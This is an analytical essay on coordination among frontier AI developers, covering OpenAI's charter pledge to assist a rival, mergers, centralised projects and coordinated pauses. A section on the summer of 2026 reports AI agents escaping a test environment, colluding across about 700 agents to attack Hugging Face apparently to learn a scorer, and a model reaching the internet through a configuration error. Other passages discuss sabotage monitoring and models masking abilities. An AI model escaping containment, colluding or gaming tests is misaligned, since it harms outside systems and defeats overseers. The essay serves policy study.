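The finding put no obligation on any other developer. In July, Anterola and colleagues had found that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a threshold equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold roughly matched the level below Critical, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold at all. Either company could therefore have built an equally capable model without crossing an equivalent threshold in its own policy. California's SB 53 didn't fill this gap, because it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing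 to meet a shared minimum standard.

OpenAI could still release models rated Critical. It released Astra with stronger safeguards, and on 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports, citing OpenAI, that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had also reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes, so releasing a dangerous capability to the right users may have made some software safer.

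The threshold affected how OpenAI worked. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, and it trained its frontier models without live internet access. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival with an equally capable model could have spent that computing power on training its next one.

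## Consolidation: one developer assisting or joining another

When OpenAI found that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold, its rivals could carry on as before. A company that fell behind would have to do much more under the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" close to AGI. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. The promise fits the rest of the charter, in which OpenAI considers its mission fulfilled if its work helps someone else build safe and beneficial AGI.

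### The terms of the promise

The charter doesn't define "value-aligned", but its other principles suggest that it means a project whose owners want AGI to benefit everyone and won't use it to harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". A rival can't easily prove such intentions to a company that has spent years competing with it. "Safety-conscious" is a bit easier to check, because a developer's tests, safeguards and past incidents leave records.

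Anthropic is an obvious candidate, but there is a lot of room to argue about whether it meets the two terms. The company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its IPO prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the same prospectus as a plan to win through recursive self-improvement, and notes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. OpenAI's directors could cite the warnings as a reason to assist Anthropic, or the plan and the shares as reasons not to.

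OpenAI's promise to help another project applies only when the leading project is already fairly safe, which is the less worrying case. A careless project that came close to AGI wouldn't qualify, and OpenAI would presumably keep racing against it. Withholding help from such a project is sensible, because OpenAI's staff could speed it up.

Whether a project is "close" to AGI depends on the definition of AGI. The charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If that work includes plumbing and nursing, AGI needs good robots and may come years later than if only office work counts.

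OpenAI's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It isn't clear whether success means building AGI or building it first, and the difference is large when developers are nearly level. Suppose three developers are level, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. If success means building it first, each has a 30% chance, so none passes 50% and nobody stops competing. If success means building it at all, each might have an 80% chance, because whatever let one succeed would probably soon work for the others. All three would then pass 50%, and if all three had made OpenAI's promise, each could claim the others' help. It is clear who should help whom only when one project is well ahead.

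The forecast also has to be more precise than forecasts usually are. Giving Cedar a 25% chance in each of the next two years implies a 44% chance over the two years combined, while giving it 30% in each year implies 51%.

OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so the promise has little practical effect until OpenAI and the rival sign a contract. They would have to negotiate that contract when both had the most at stake. The rival could also refuse, since a leading developer may not want hundreds of people from its main competitor reading its code.

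### What assisting could involve

Computing power is probably the easiest resource for one developer to provide to another. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models. The deal is commercial, and SpaceXAI didn't promise to stop competing, but it means one developer can already run its work on another's chips.

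If Birch's chips double Cedar's computing power and Cedar uses them to train bigger models, AGI arrives sooner and researchers have less time at each level of capability. The charter does not require the assisted project to slow down. An agreement could reserve Birch's chips for safety research, but Cedar might then move its existing safety work onto them and use its own chips for training. The agreement would therefore have to limit Cedar's training as well.

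New staff slow a project down before they speed it up. Suppose 400 researchers from Birch join 400 at Cedar. For the first three months, the newcomers get nothing done and each takes up one day a week of a Cedar researcher's time, so Cedar loses a fifth of its research, or 240 researcher-months. From the fourth month, the newcomers add 400 researcher-months a month and make up the loss in under three weeks. Moving staff is therefore worthwhile if more than about four months remain and there are enough chips for 800 people's experiments. However, Birch can't order its researchers to work for Cedar, and some would rather resign.

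Birch could also hand over the weights of its best model. Cedar could use that model to check its own for sabotage, even if it had little use for a weaker model as a product. Because another company trained it on different data, Birch's model might catch sabotage that a second copy of Cedar's model would overlook or conceal. However, sharing the weights would give thieves another place to steal them from.

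Money would probably matter least to the leading developer. Anthropic, for example, has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi. Money would matter more to the company that stopped, because it would still have to pay for chips it had ordered.

### Who decides

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). The charter leaves it to OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies for assistance. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the operating agreement that governed OpenAI's business before 2025, which put the mission and the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

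In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have separated the business from the nonprofit that controlled it. The proposal did not mention the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. One was that the new for-profit company must adopt the charter as the principles by which it carries out its mission. A Delaware official called this a key concession, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had objected to the original plan. The coalition says the promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it hadn't done.

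The directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must put the mission ahead of profit only on safety and security issues. The attorneys general define these as whatever the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, does or decides. The committee can halt the release of a model, so it could probably make OpenAI stop competing for a while. But its published powers don't clearly allow it to send OpenAI's staff or chips to a rival. If the directors treated such a transfer as a business decision, they could weigh shareholders' interests against the mission.

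Mostly the same people would be deciding on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by critics of the restructuring, reports that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of them is Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. If it voted against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. That level of agreement would be rare, but a proposal to give up OpenAI's business might produce it.

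### Whether OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026 a blog post argued that OpenAI had met its charter's condition for surrendering the race to AGI. According to daily.dev's summary, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the post bases this on Altman's predictions, which had shifted to put AGI about two years away, and on leaderboards that ranked OpenAI's flagship models behind Anthropic's and Google's.

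The forecast is the stronger half of the argument, because a best guess of two years implies roughly even odds that AGI will arrive by then, and OpenAI can hardly reject its own chief executive's view. But the forecast doesn't imply that a particular rival will build it.

Leaderboards are weak evidence on that point because they rank only released models and the order changes quickly. By the third quarter, thezvi thought Anthropic was going through a rough patch in model quality and struggling relative to OpenAI, whose Astra had impressed people. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Anthropic in March, they would have joined a company that fell behind within months, though their help might have prevented this.

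OpenAI would also have had to judge Anthropic or Google value-aligned and safety-conscious, and reach an agreement with that company, so it probably didn't break its promise in March. The post's broader point about the gap between founding principles and economic incentives is more convincing, because a promise with this many conditions is easy to keep without ever doing anything.

### The principles of April 2026

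Altman's *Our principles* (26 April 2026) listed five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It didn't include a promise to stop competing with another developer and assist it, or mention the charter, which stayed online. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observes that the emphasis moved from long-term risks and the responsible development of AGI to AI's present effects on society.

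The resilience principle comes closest to the old promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious problems, "before proceeding further with our work". This could apply even if OpenAI were in the lead, and it wouldn't require anyone to stop competing permanently, so it is closer to a coordinated pause than to consolidation. But Altman presents it only as an expectation and names no trigger. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* also points out that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course under the adaptability principle.

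In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work, although the attorneys general had required it to use the charter for that purpose. Altman had promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain whether the new ones replace the charter or apply alongside it. The agreement with the attorneys general is the best reason to think that the charter's promise to assist a rival still holds. They could probably sue OpenAI for abandoning the charter altogether, but it would be much harder to prove that a rival had met the promise's undefined condition.

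By 30 November, OpenAI was arguing for an industry in which many companies can succeed, instead of a race to produce a "sole winner". A company that believes this has both a principled and a commercial reason not to join a rival.

### Mergers and pooled safety work

In a full merger, two developers become one company with one board, so they can't disagree over the terms of assistance and start racing again. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, having fewer teams tends to give the leader a larger lead and more room for precautions. But a merger takes time because shareholders have to agree on what each company is worth, and competition law may forbid the deal. OpenAI would also have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any deal that changed who controlled it.

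A joint safety project is much less drastic. Alder, Birch and Cedar might keep competing but each give a tenth of their chips to a shared laboratory and lend it researchers. If each company would otherwise have used 20 units of computing power on the same experiment, the laboratory can run it once and have 40 units left. It should probably use some of those to have a separate team repeat the experiment, because separate teams catch each other's mistakes.

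The joint laboratory doesn't slow anyone down. Each member might cut its own safety work by as much as it contributed, leaving the total amount of safety work unchanged. The laboratory would also need to study the members' best models, which are probably what they least want to show each other.

### A single centralised project

The most extreme form is a single AGI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a version in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, but does not argue that it should. The government might not need to nationalise any company. It could perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make companies accept contracts and to control who gets chips, though people dispute how far those powers reach.

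A single project could set one list of pause thresholds without fearing that a less careful company would overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes detailed rules for reporting and stopping:

1. Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) has grown by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. The levels that require a report are well below those that require a pause.
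2. Urgent warnings go through a channel like CRITIC, an American system for time-sensitive intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
3. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once through a designated colleague. The project keeps this colleague away from the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
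4. Whoever called the halt justifies it in writing, perhaps within an hour. If the threat seems credible, the question goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The President can also order a halt.
5. The board must approve each model before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use and before any expansion of its permissions. Each approval requires a safety case and a supermajority.

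The growth factor in the first rule greatly affects how often a developer tests its models. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase in effective compute would therefore have led to six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

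Staff with the power to halt training could abuse it to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of this risk, because any pause longer than an hour would need senior approval. Restarting training is a harder problem. She doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before developers can train one, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

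A project would follow these rules only if its leaders were willing to wait. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A government that founded a project for that purpose might not delay it over a missing safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse herself warns that the project may tolerate some risk of catastrophe because it fears adversaries will overtake it. Centralisation would end the race between American companies, but it could make the race between countries worse.

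### Whether fewer projects would be safer

Consolidation lengthens the leader's lead only if its closest competitor joins. If Cedar is three months ahead of Birch and twelve months ahead of Alder, its lead grows to twelve months if Birch joins, but stays at three if only Alder does. Because the leading American developers are so close together, a single pairing would probably gain very little time.

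A merged project is a single point of failure for theft, since one break-in could expose everything, but merging can reduce the risk from misalignment. Suppose Birch and Cedar each have an independent 20% chance of building a misaligned AGI that causes a worldwide catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 36%, so a merged project with a 20% risk would be safer. A second project is useful as a backup only if it can detect or contain the first one's failure.

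However, separate projects can be very good at detecting failures. If two teams each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time. Rivals also have a reason to look for faults in each other's models, and a worried employee can leave for a competitor. In a merged project, everyone answers to the same leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes partly replacing the lost checks with an internal audit team, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks, and a channel for dissent. These would help, but the staff involved would not have a competitor's motive to find faults.

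A joint project would also concentrate power. In September 2026 Altman named this as one of two ways AI progress could go catastrophically wrong, along with loss of control. He wrote that the results "could be extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he wants to prevent any single laboratory or country from gaining outsized power. This is a strong objection to a joint project, even though it is convenient for a company that might otherwise have to give way to a rival. Whoever controlled the only AGI would have no competitor able to match its capabilities. A government project would give that control to people who already command an army, and Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs among the emergencies it would have to plan for.

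The objection that consolidation concentrates power deserves less weight the more likely misaligned AGI is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 30% might accept a lot of concentrated power to halve it, while someone who puts it at 1% probably wouldn't. A joint safety project concentrates much less power than a merger, but does less to reduce racing between developers.

The prospect of consolidation could itself cause a race, because leading on the day of the trigger becomes far more valuable if the leader receives everyone else's staff and chips. The charter's requirement that the project be safety-conscious reduces this incentive a little, since a reckless leader would not receive them. A better remedy would be to fix each developer's share of control before anyone knows who will lead. For example, Alder, Birch and Cedar might each take a third of the board seats and revenue,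 wherever the work was done.

Fixed shares would also give investors something in return for stopping, which they would demand. In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit business, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Even OpenAI's nonprofit stands to lose from stopping, because it has a right to additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the nonprofit favour speed.

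Suppliers also have claims on a developer. Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it is buying is available, which it expects in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of the $16.8 billion in revenue that thezvi gives for Anthropic's third quarter. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude in order to assist a rival, somebody would have to take over the contract.

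### How early consolidation would have to begin

Consolidation probably takes longer to set up than a pause, so it needs a lower threshold. The table uses the earlier trigger formula, with a dangerous time horizon of 160 hours, a doubling time of four months and no margin for measurement error. The set-up times are guesses.

| Form | Set-up time | Trigger if members can then hold capability still | Trigger if they need another year while capability keeps rising |
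|---|---|---|---|
| Lending chips | 2 months | 113 hours | 14 hours |
| Moving staff | 4 months | 80 hours | 10 hours |
| Full merger | 12 months | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. On these numbers, the time to begin a merger has probably passed even under the easier assumption, and it is too late for anything in the last column. The easier assumption also requires nearly every developer close to the frontier to join, because otherwise a project that stopped increasing its capability would soon lose its lead.

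What each partner can contribute changes as capability rises. If AI led nearly all of the leading company's research, another 400 researchers would barely speed up the work, while more chips to run the AI systems might add a lot. The project would still need people to check those systems, and researchers from a rival might be good at it because they wouldn't yet have learned to trust the leader's models. But they would need time to learn how the models worked, so staff should move before AI does most of the research, though chips would be useful at any stage.

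Consolidating very early also has drawbacks. In early 2024, when time horizons were still measured in minutes, developers could hardly have known which project to join. Several independent companies would probably have tried more approaches to safety than a single company would.

The charter's two years therefore seems like enough warning for a year-long merger and a year of joint work. If time horizons double every four months, they double six times in two years. A developer who expected AGI at a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, would then have to act when the horizon reached about 31 hours. The charter's version is hard to apply because nobody can be sure AGI was two years away until it has arrived. A time horizon describes AGI less well than the charter's definition does, but METR can at least try to measure it beforehand.

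## Coordinated pauses

Developers can pause much sooner than they can merge, because in a pause each keeps its own staff, chips and shareholders and only stops certain work for a while. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how several developers could pause together.

### The five steps

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or manipulating people. A model "fails" by showing such an ability, so stronger models are more likely to fail.
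2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure, either directly, from a public announcement or through a third party. They stop work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Developers resume once they have met certain safety thresholds.

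During the pause, developers halt current training runs, including fine-tuning, and postpone scheduled ones. They don't release the failed model or similar ones. They also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. They can do this only if those models run on servers they control, so participants can't publish the weights of a frontier model. Finally, they stop publishing research that would help others build a similar model, though Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should also stop doing that research.

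The hypothetical agreement let Alder, Birch and Cedar keep selling their existing models. Restricting those models too would weaken the incentive to race for a lead before the pause, but Cedar would lose more by failing a test, so it would have more reason to make its tests easy to pass. Birch's customers could also lose a model that had passed every test, just because it resembled Cedar's.

Alaga and Schuett want the danger threshold to be high, because pausing is so disruptive, but low enough to catch the models that could do severe harm. They don't propose a threshold, and they call the right balance an open question. They also don't define "similar" models, though they suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or compute.

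Suppose a similar model is one that used at least half as much training compute. If Cedar's model fails, Birch, which has used 70% as much compute, has to stop, but Alder, at 30%, can keep training until it reaches 50%. With better methods, Alder might match Cedar's model without reaching that limit. If a similar model is one with the same architecture, developers might also have to stop training small models that couldn't hurt anyone. It would probably be better to define similarity by the failed test itself, so that developers have to stop training any model that scores at least half as high as Cedar's. They would then have to test models often during training, which would be expensive, but the pause would cover the models closest to having the dangerous ability.

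### Who makes developers stop

*Coordinated Pausing* compares four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Why developers pause | Who tests | Who monitors the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody formally, though staff may blow the whistle | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
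| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | That auditor | That auditor | That auditor |
| Legal requirement | The law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start because it needs no contract or law. Developers publish their test results, outsiders comment, and a bad result creates pressure to stop. Alaga and Schuett like this version least. Developers choose their own tests, and public pressure may fade just when a model becomes very profitable. Outsiders also can't object to a model they don't know about, such as one a developer supplies confidentially to a single large customer.

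A contract adds penalties, but a developer can decide to pay them. If Cedar expects three more months of training to be worth $20 billion, a $5 billion penalty won't stop it. Alaga and Schuett suggest making penalties large and tying them to revenue. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could instead make pausing a condition of membership. Separate agreements with a third party would probably raise fewer competition-law problems than one contract between rivals.

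Legal requirements offer the best chance of compliance, and they are the only version of a coordinated pause in which an elected government has a say. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually face such requirements. But legislation takes time, companies may lobby to weaken it, and a regulator may choose not to enforce it.

They consider the mutual auditor close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, with less bias than developers testing themselves. It would have access to the models, so it could partly check that developers had paused, and it could start work without a new law. Developers would still have to trust it with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars.

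But nothing commits the developers to sharing one auditor. Auditing frontier developers should be profitable, so other firms will want to do it, and a developer choosing between them has reason to hire the one whose tests it expects to pass. Auditors might then compete to be lenient. A developer that loses billions to a pause might also sue the auditor that called it, and a small testing organisation could be afraid to fail a model if one lawsuit might bankrupt it. The contracts could protect an auditor that acts in good faith, and the developers could all agree not to change auditors without each other's consent. Alaga and Schuett don't propose either clause, though both seem essential.

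They consider using several auditors, which would catch more kinds of failure, but note that a lagging developer might then want to trigger a pause to catch up. Suppose Alder, which has the weakest product, hires a very strict auditor and its model fails. Cedar and Birch have to stop as well. Alder has the least revenue to lose, and it can spend the pause learning methods the leaders already know. If the definition of "similar" leaves out Alder's smaller models, Alder can also keep training those.

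A leading developer might also fake a failed test so that a pause keeps its rivals from catching up. Alaga and Schuett hope that open testing and whistleblowers would discourage this. A second auditor could also repeat any failed test within a few days, before the other developers had to stop for long. A repeat test would do little against a lagging developer whose model really was dangerous, but the pause would then be justified whatever that developer's motive.

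### What the surveyed experts agreed to

*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey in which 93% of respondents agreed that AGI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported the survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Agreement with the pausing statement averaged 1.6 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

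This is weaker support for the scheme than it looks. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves, mostly people with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledge that the abstract wording probably raised agreement. For example, someone who thinks no model will be dangerous for fifty years can still agree to pause when one is "sufficiently" dangerous. Respondents from the AI companies, which would have to pause, agreed less on average than everyone else (1.4 compared with 1.9), though with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant.

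The statement is about a laboratory's own development process and doesn't mention stopping because a rival's model has failed. The statement closest to the notification step, that laboratories should tell each other before deploying powerful models, averaged 0.4, the lowest of all 50 statements. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have considered this infeasible rather than undesirable. The survey shows that experts accepted pausing in principle in 2023, but it provides very little evidence about whether they wanted developers to pause together.

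### From a promise to a list of conditions

*Coordinated Pausing* notes that Anthropic's 2023 policy included commitments to stop training and deploying models that failed its assessments. In February 2026 the company dropped its general pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, regardless of what its rivals did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

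This makes some sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader may prefer to race if it expects its rival to race. But it removes the pledge when the pledge would have mattered most. A company with a long lead can stop for a few months without losing first place, so it hardly needs a pledge.

Four months later Anthropic described what would make it pause. Scientific American dates *When AI builds itself* to 4 June 2026. In it, Anthropic writes that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and lists what a meaningful pause would need:

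- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

If systems for verifying a pause existed, Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause when other frontier developers verifiably did so. This prediction is weaker than a promise. The company argues that it could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front. It also warns that verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and notes that the systems for checking arms-control treaties took decades to build.

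The list is sensible, and its last item closely matches the parts of a coordination point. But requiring so many parties makes a pause unlikely. If five developers must join and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five do is only 33%. In practice their decisions would depend on each other, which could raise or lower that chance. If each waits for the others, none will join. They could avoid this by signing a contract that takes effect only once all five have signed, so that no company risks anything by signing early. A company that refused to sign such a contract would find it harder to blame its rivals.

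Some readers doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. It describes the document as a call for the major laboratories to slow or pause, which goes further than Anthropic's wording. The suspicion is still reasonable, because a conditional offer to pause doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until the conditions are met. Anthropic's spending on building the verification systems would be better evidence of its intentions than the offer's timing.

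### The 2023 letter and the summer of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No frontier developer paused in response. The letter said the pause should be verifiable and include all the main developers, but it didn't contain a contract or name anyone to do the verifying. Because OpenAI already had GPT-4, its rivals could have used the six months to catch up while OpenAI held off training a more powerful model. Alaga and Schuett note that the letter wasn't tied to any evaluation of dangerous capabilities, so a developer could agree that such capabilities would justify stopping and still see no reason to stop that spring.

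Three years later, developers did stop some of their work after something went wrong in their own laboratories. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other, unnamed services. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked.

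OpenAI responded by stopping all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then reviewed each research workload before letting it resume.

The next stop began with OpenAI's finding about Astra's cyber capabilities, published on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was responding to a capability finding rather than to harm the model had done.

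On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company linked the slowdown to both the attack and the Astra finding, and Fortune reports that it says its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the attack specifically. Fortune calls this OpenAI's first pause in development over safety.

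OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The table lists what stopped each time.

| Prompted by | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Frontier models in research clusters executing code or using internet-connected tools | Varied by workload | Reviewed each workload and added controls |
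| Astra finding | Astra workloads below its strictest security standard | Many were still on hold on 18 August | Moved them to more secure environments, safety research first |
| Both | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring |
| Both | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
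| A research model reaching the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Tested its defences and repaired the flaws it found |

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This pause, too, seems to have followed incidents rather than a capability finding.

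Each of these pauses was unilateral. OpenAI decided when to stop and when it had done enough to restart, and no agreement required a rival to stop too. The same is true of Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model.

The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop and restart major training without collapsing, which some investors might have doubted. But they were short, and OpenAI continued with other research and its products during the August pause. If time horizons double every four months, 11 days of progress lengthens them by only about 6%. A company whose rivals are a few months behind can pause that long and keep its lead. It might behave very differently if it had to stop for six months.

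The incidents also suggest that a joint agreement should have more than one kind of trigger. A capability test can give warning before any harm happens, but companies can dispute the score. They would find it much harder to dispute whether an agent broke into somebody else's computers. An incident also shows that a model will use a dangerous capability, at least in that situation. But developers with better monitoring will find more incidents, so they would have to pause more often than careless rivals. Developers could reduce this problem by setting a common monitoring standard and treating failure to report an incident as a more serious breach than the incident itself.

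### Why the end is harder to write than the beginning

Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold and the safety threshold "two sides of the same coin", and suggest that a model may have to pass harder and more varied tests before work resumes. This works if safety research can remove the dangerous ability. Often it can't, or the developer will want to keep the ability because it is also useful. For example, the skill that lets a model break into a network also lets it find flaws for defenders to fix. After a pause, Cedar's model will probably still have the ability that made it fail.

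If the condition for ending a pause is another test of the same ability, a developer can meet it by training the model to refuse the test's tasks. The model would then look safe while keeping the ability, and somebody might find a way around the refusals soon afterwards. So although a model's abilities can be the trigger for a pause, ending it usually has to depend on whether the developer can control the model or trust what it tends to do, which is much harder to measure.

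One successful attack shows that a model can attack a network, but evaluators can't prove that a model will never misbehave, however many well-behaved runs they see. If they watch it carry out 1,000 tasks and see no sabotage, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a developer whose agents do a million tasks a day would face 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without sabotage, and even those would prove little if the model could tell that it was being tested.

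The exit test that Alder, Birch and Cedar chose avoids some of this by testing the companies' monitoring instead of their models' intentions. Each company has to catch at least 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. But a company can keep taking the test until it passes. If Birch's monitoring catches 93% of such acts, Birch has a 29% chance of passing on any one attempt and a 75% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts. The institute could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, raising the standard each time or counting the results of all attempts together. It would also need to plant new kinds of sabotage each time, or Birch could learn to recognise the old ones.

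OpenAI's autumn restart shows how difficult even a narrow exit condition can be to meet. The company had to secure its research environments, which is easier to test than alignment. It set teams of agents to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed on 1 October. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

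On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported different vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An exit condition of "no known vulnerabilities" would reward a company for not looking very hard. A better condition would require a fixed amount of attack testing by people or agents that the developer didn't choose.

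The August restart is another warning. OpenAI had wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest run. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place, and 23 days later a research model reached the internet. The restarted run may have been unrelated, but the requirements clearly hadn't closed every hole in OpenAI's research environments.

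Under a joint pause, developers would also need to know immediately when one of them restarts. OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days after it happened. A rival that had paused because OpenAI did could have lost three weeks, and would have been less likely to pause the next time.

The parties' incentives also change by the end of a pause. They write the trigger while they are all still earning money and don't know whose model will cross it. When they apply the exit condition, each day is costing them revenue, so most of them will press the adjudicator to let them restart. A laggard that is catching up may press for the pause to continue. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed does. They also think that whoever makes the decision will probably need discretion, because the decision depends on technical, social and organisational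 factors. That discretion could leave the decision open to pressure from the parties.

An agreement therefore has to specify what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. If developers may resume only once the adjudicator finds that it is safe, an unsolved research problem could keep them stopped for years. If the pause ends after 90 days unless the adjudicator finds that the danger remains, they will resume without knowing whether it is safe. Companies would probably sign only the second kind of agreement, and people who think that misaligned AGI could kill everyone would see little point in it. One compromise is a 90-day pause that the adjudicator can extend, each time naming the missing evidence. Developers would then know what to work on, and the adjudicator couldn't prolong the pause because of vague unease.

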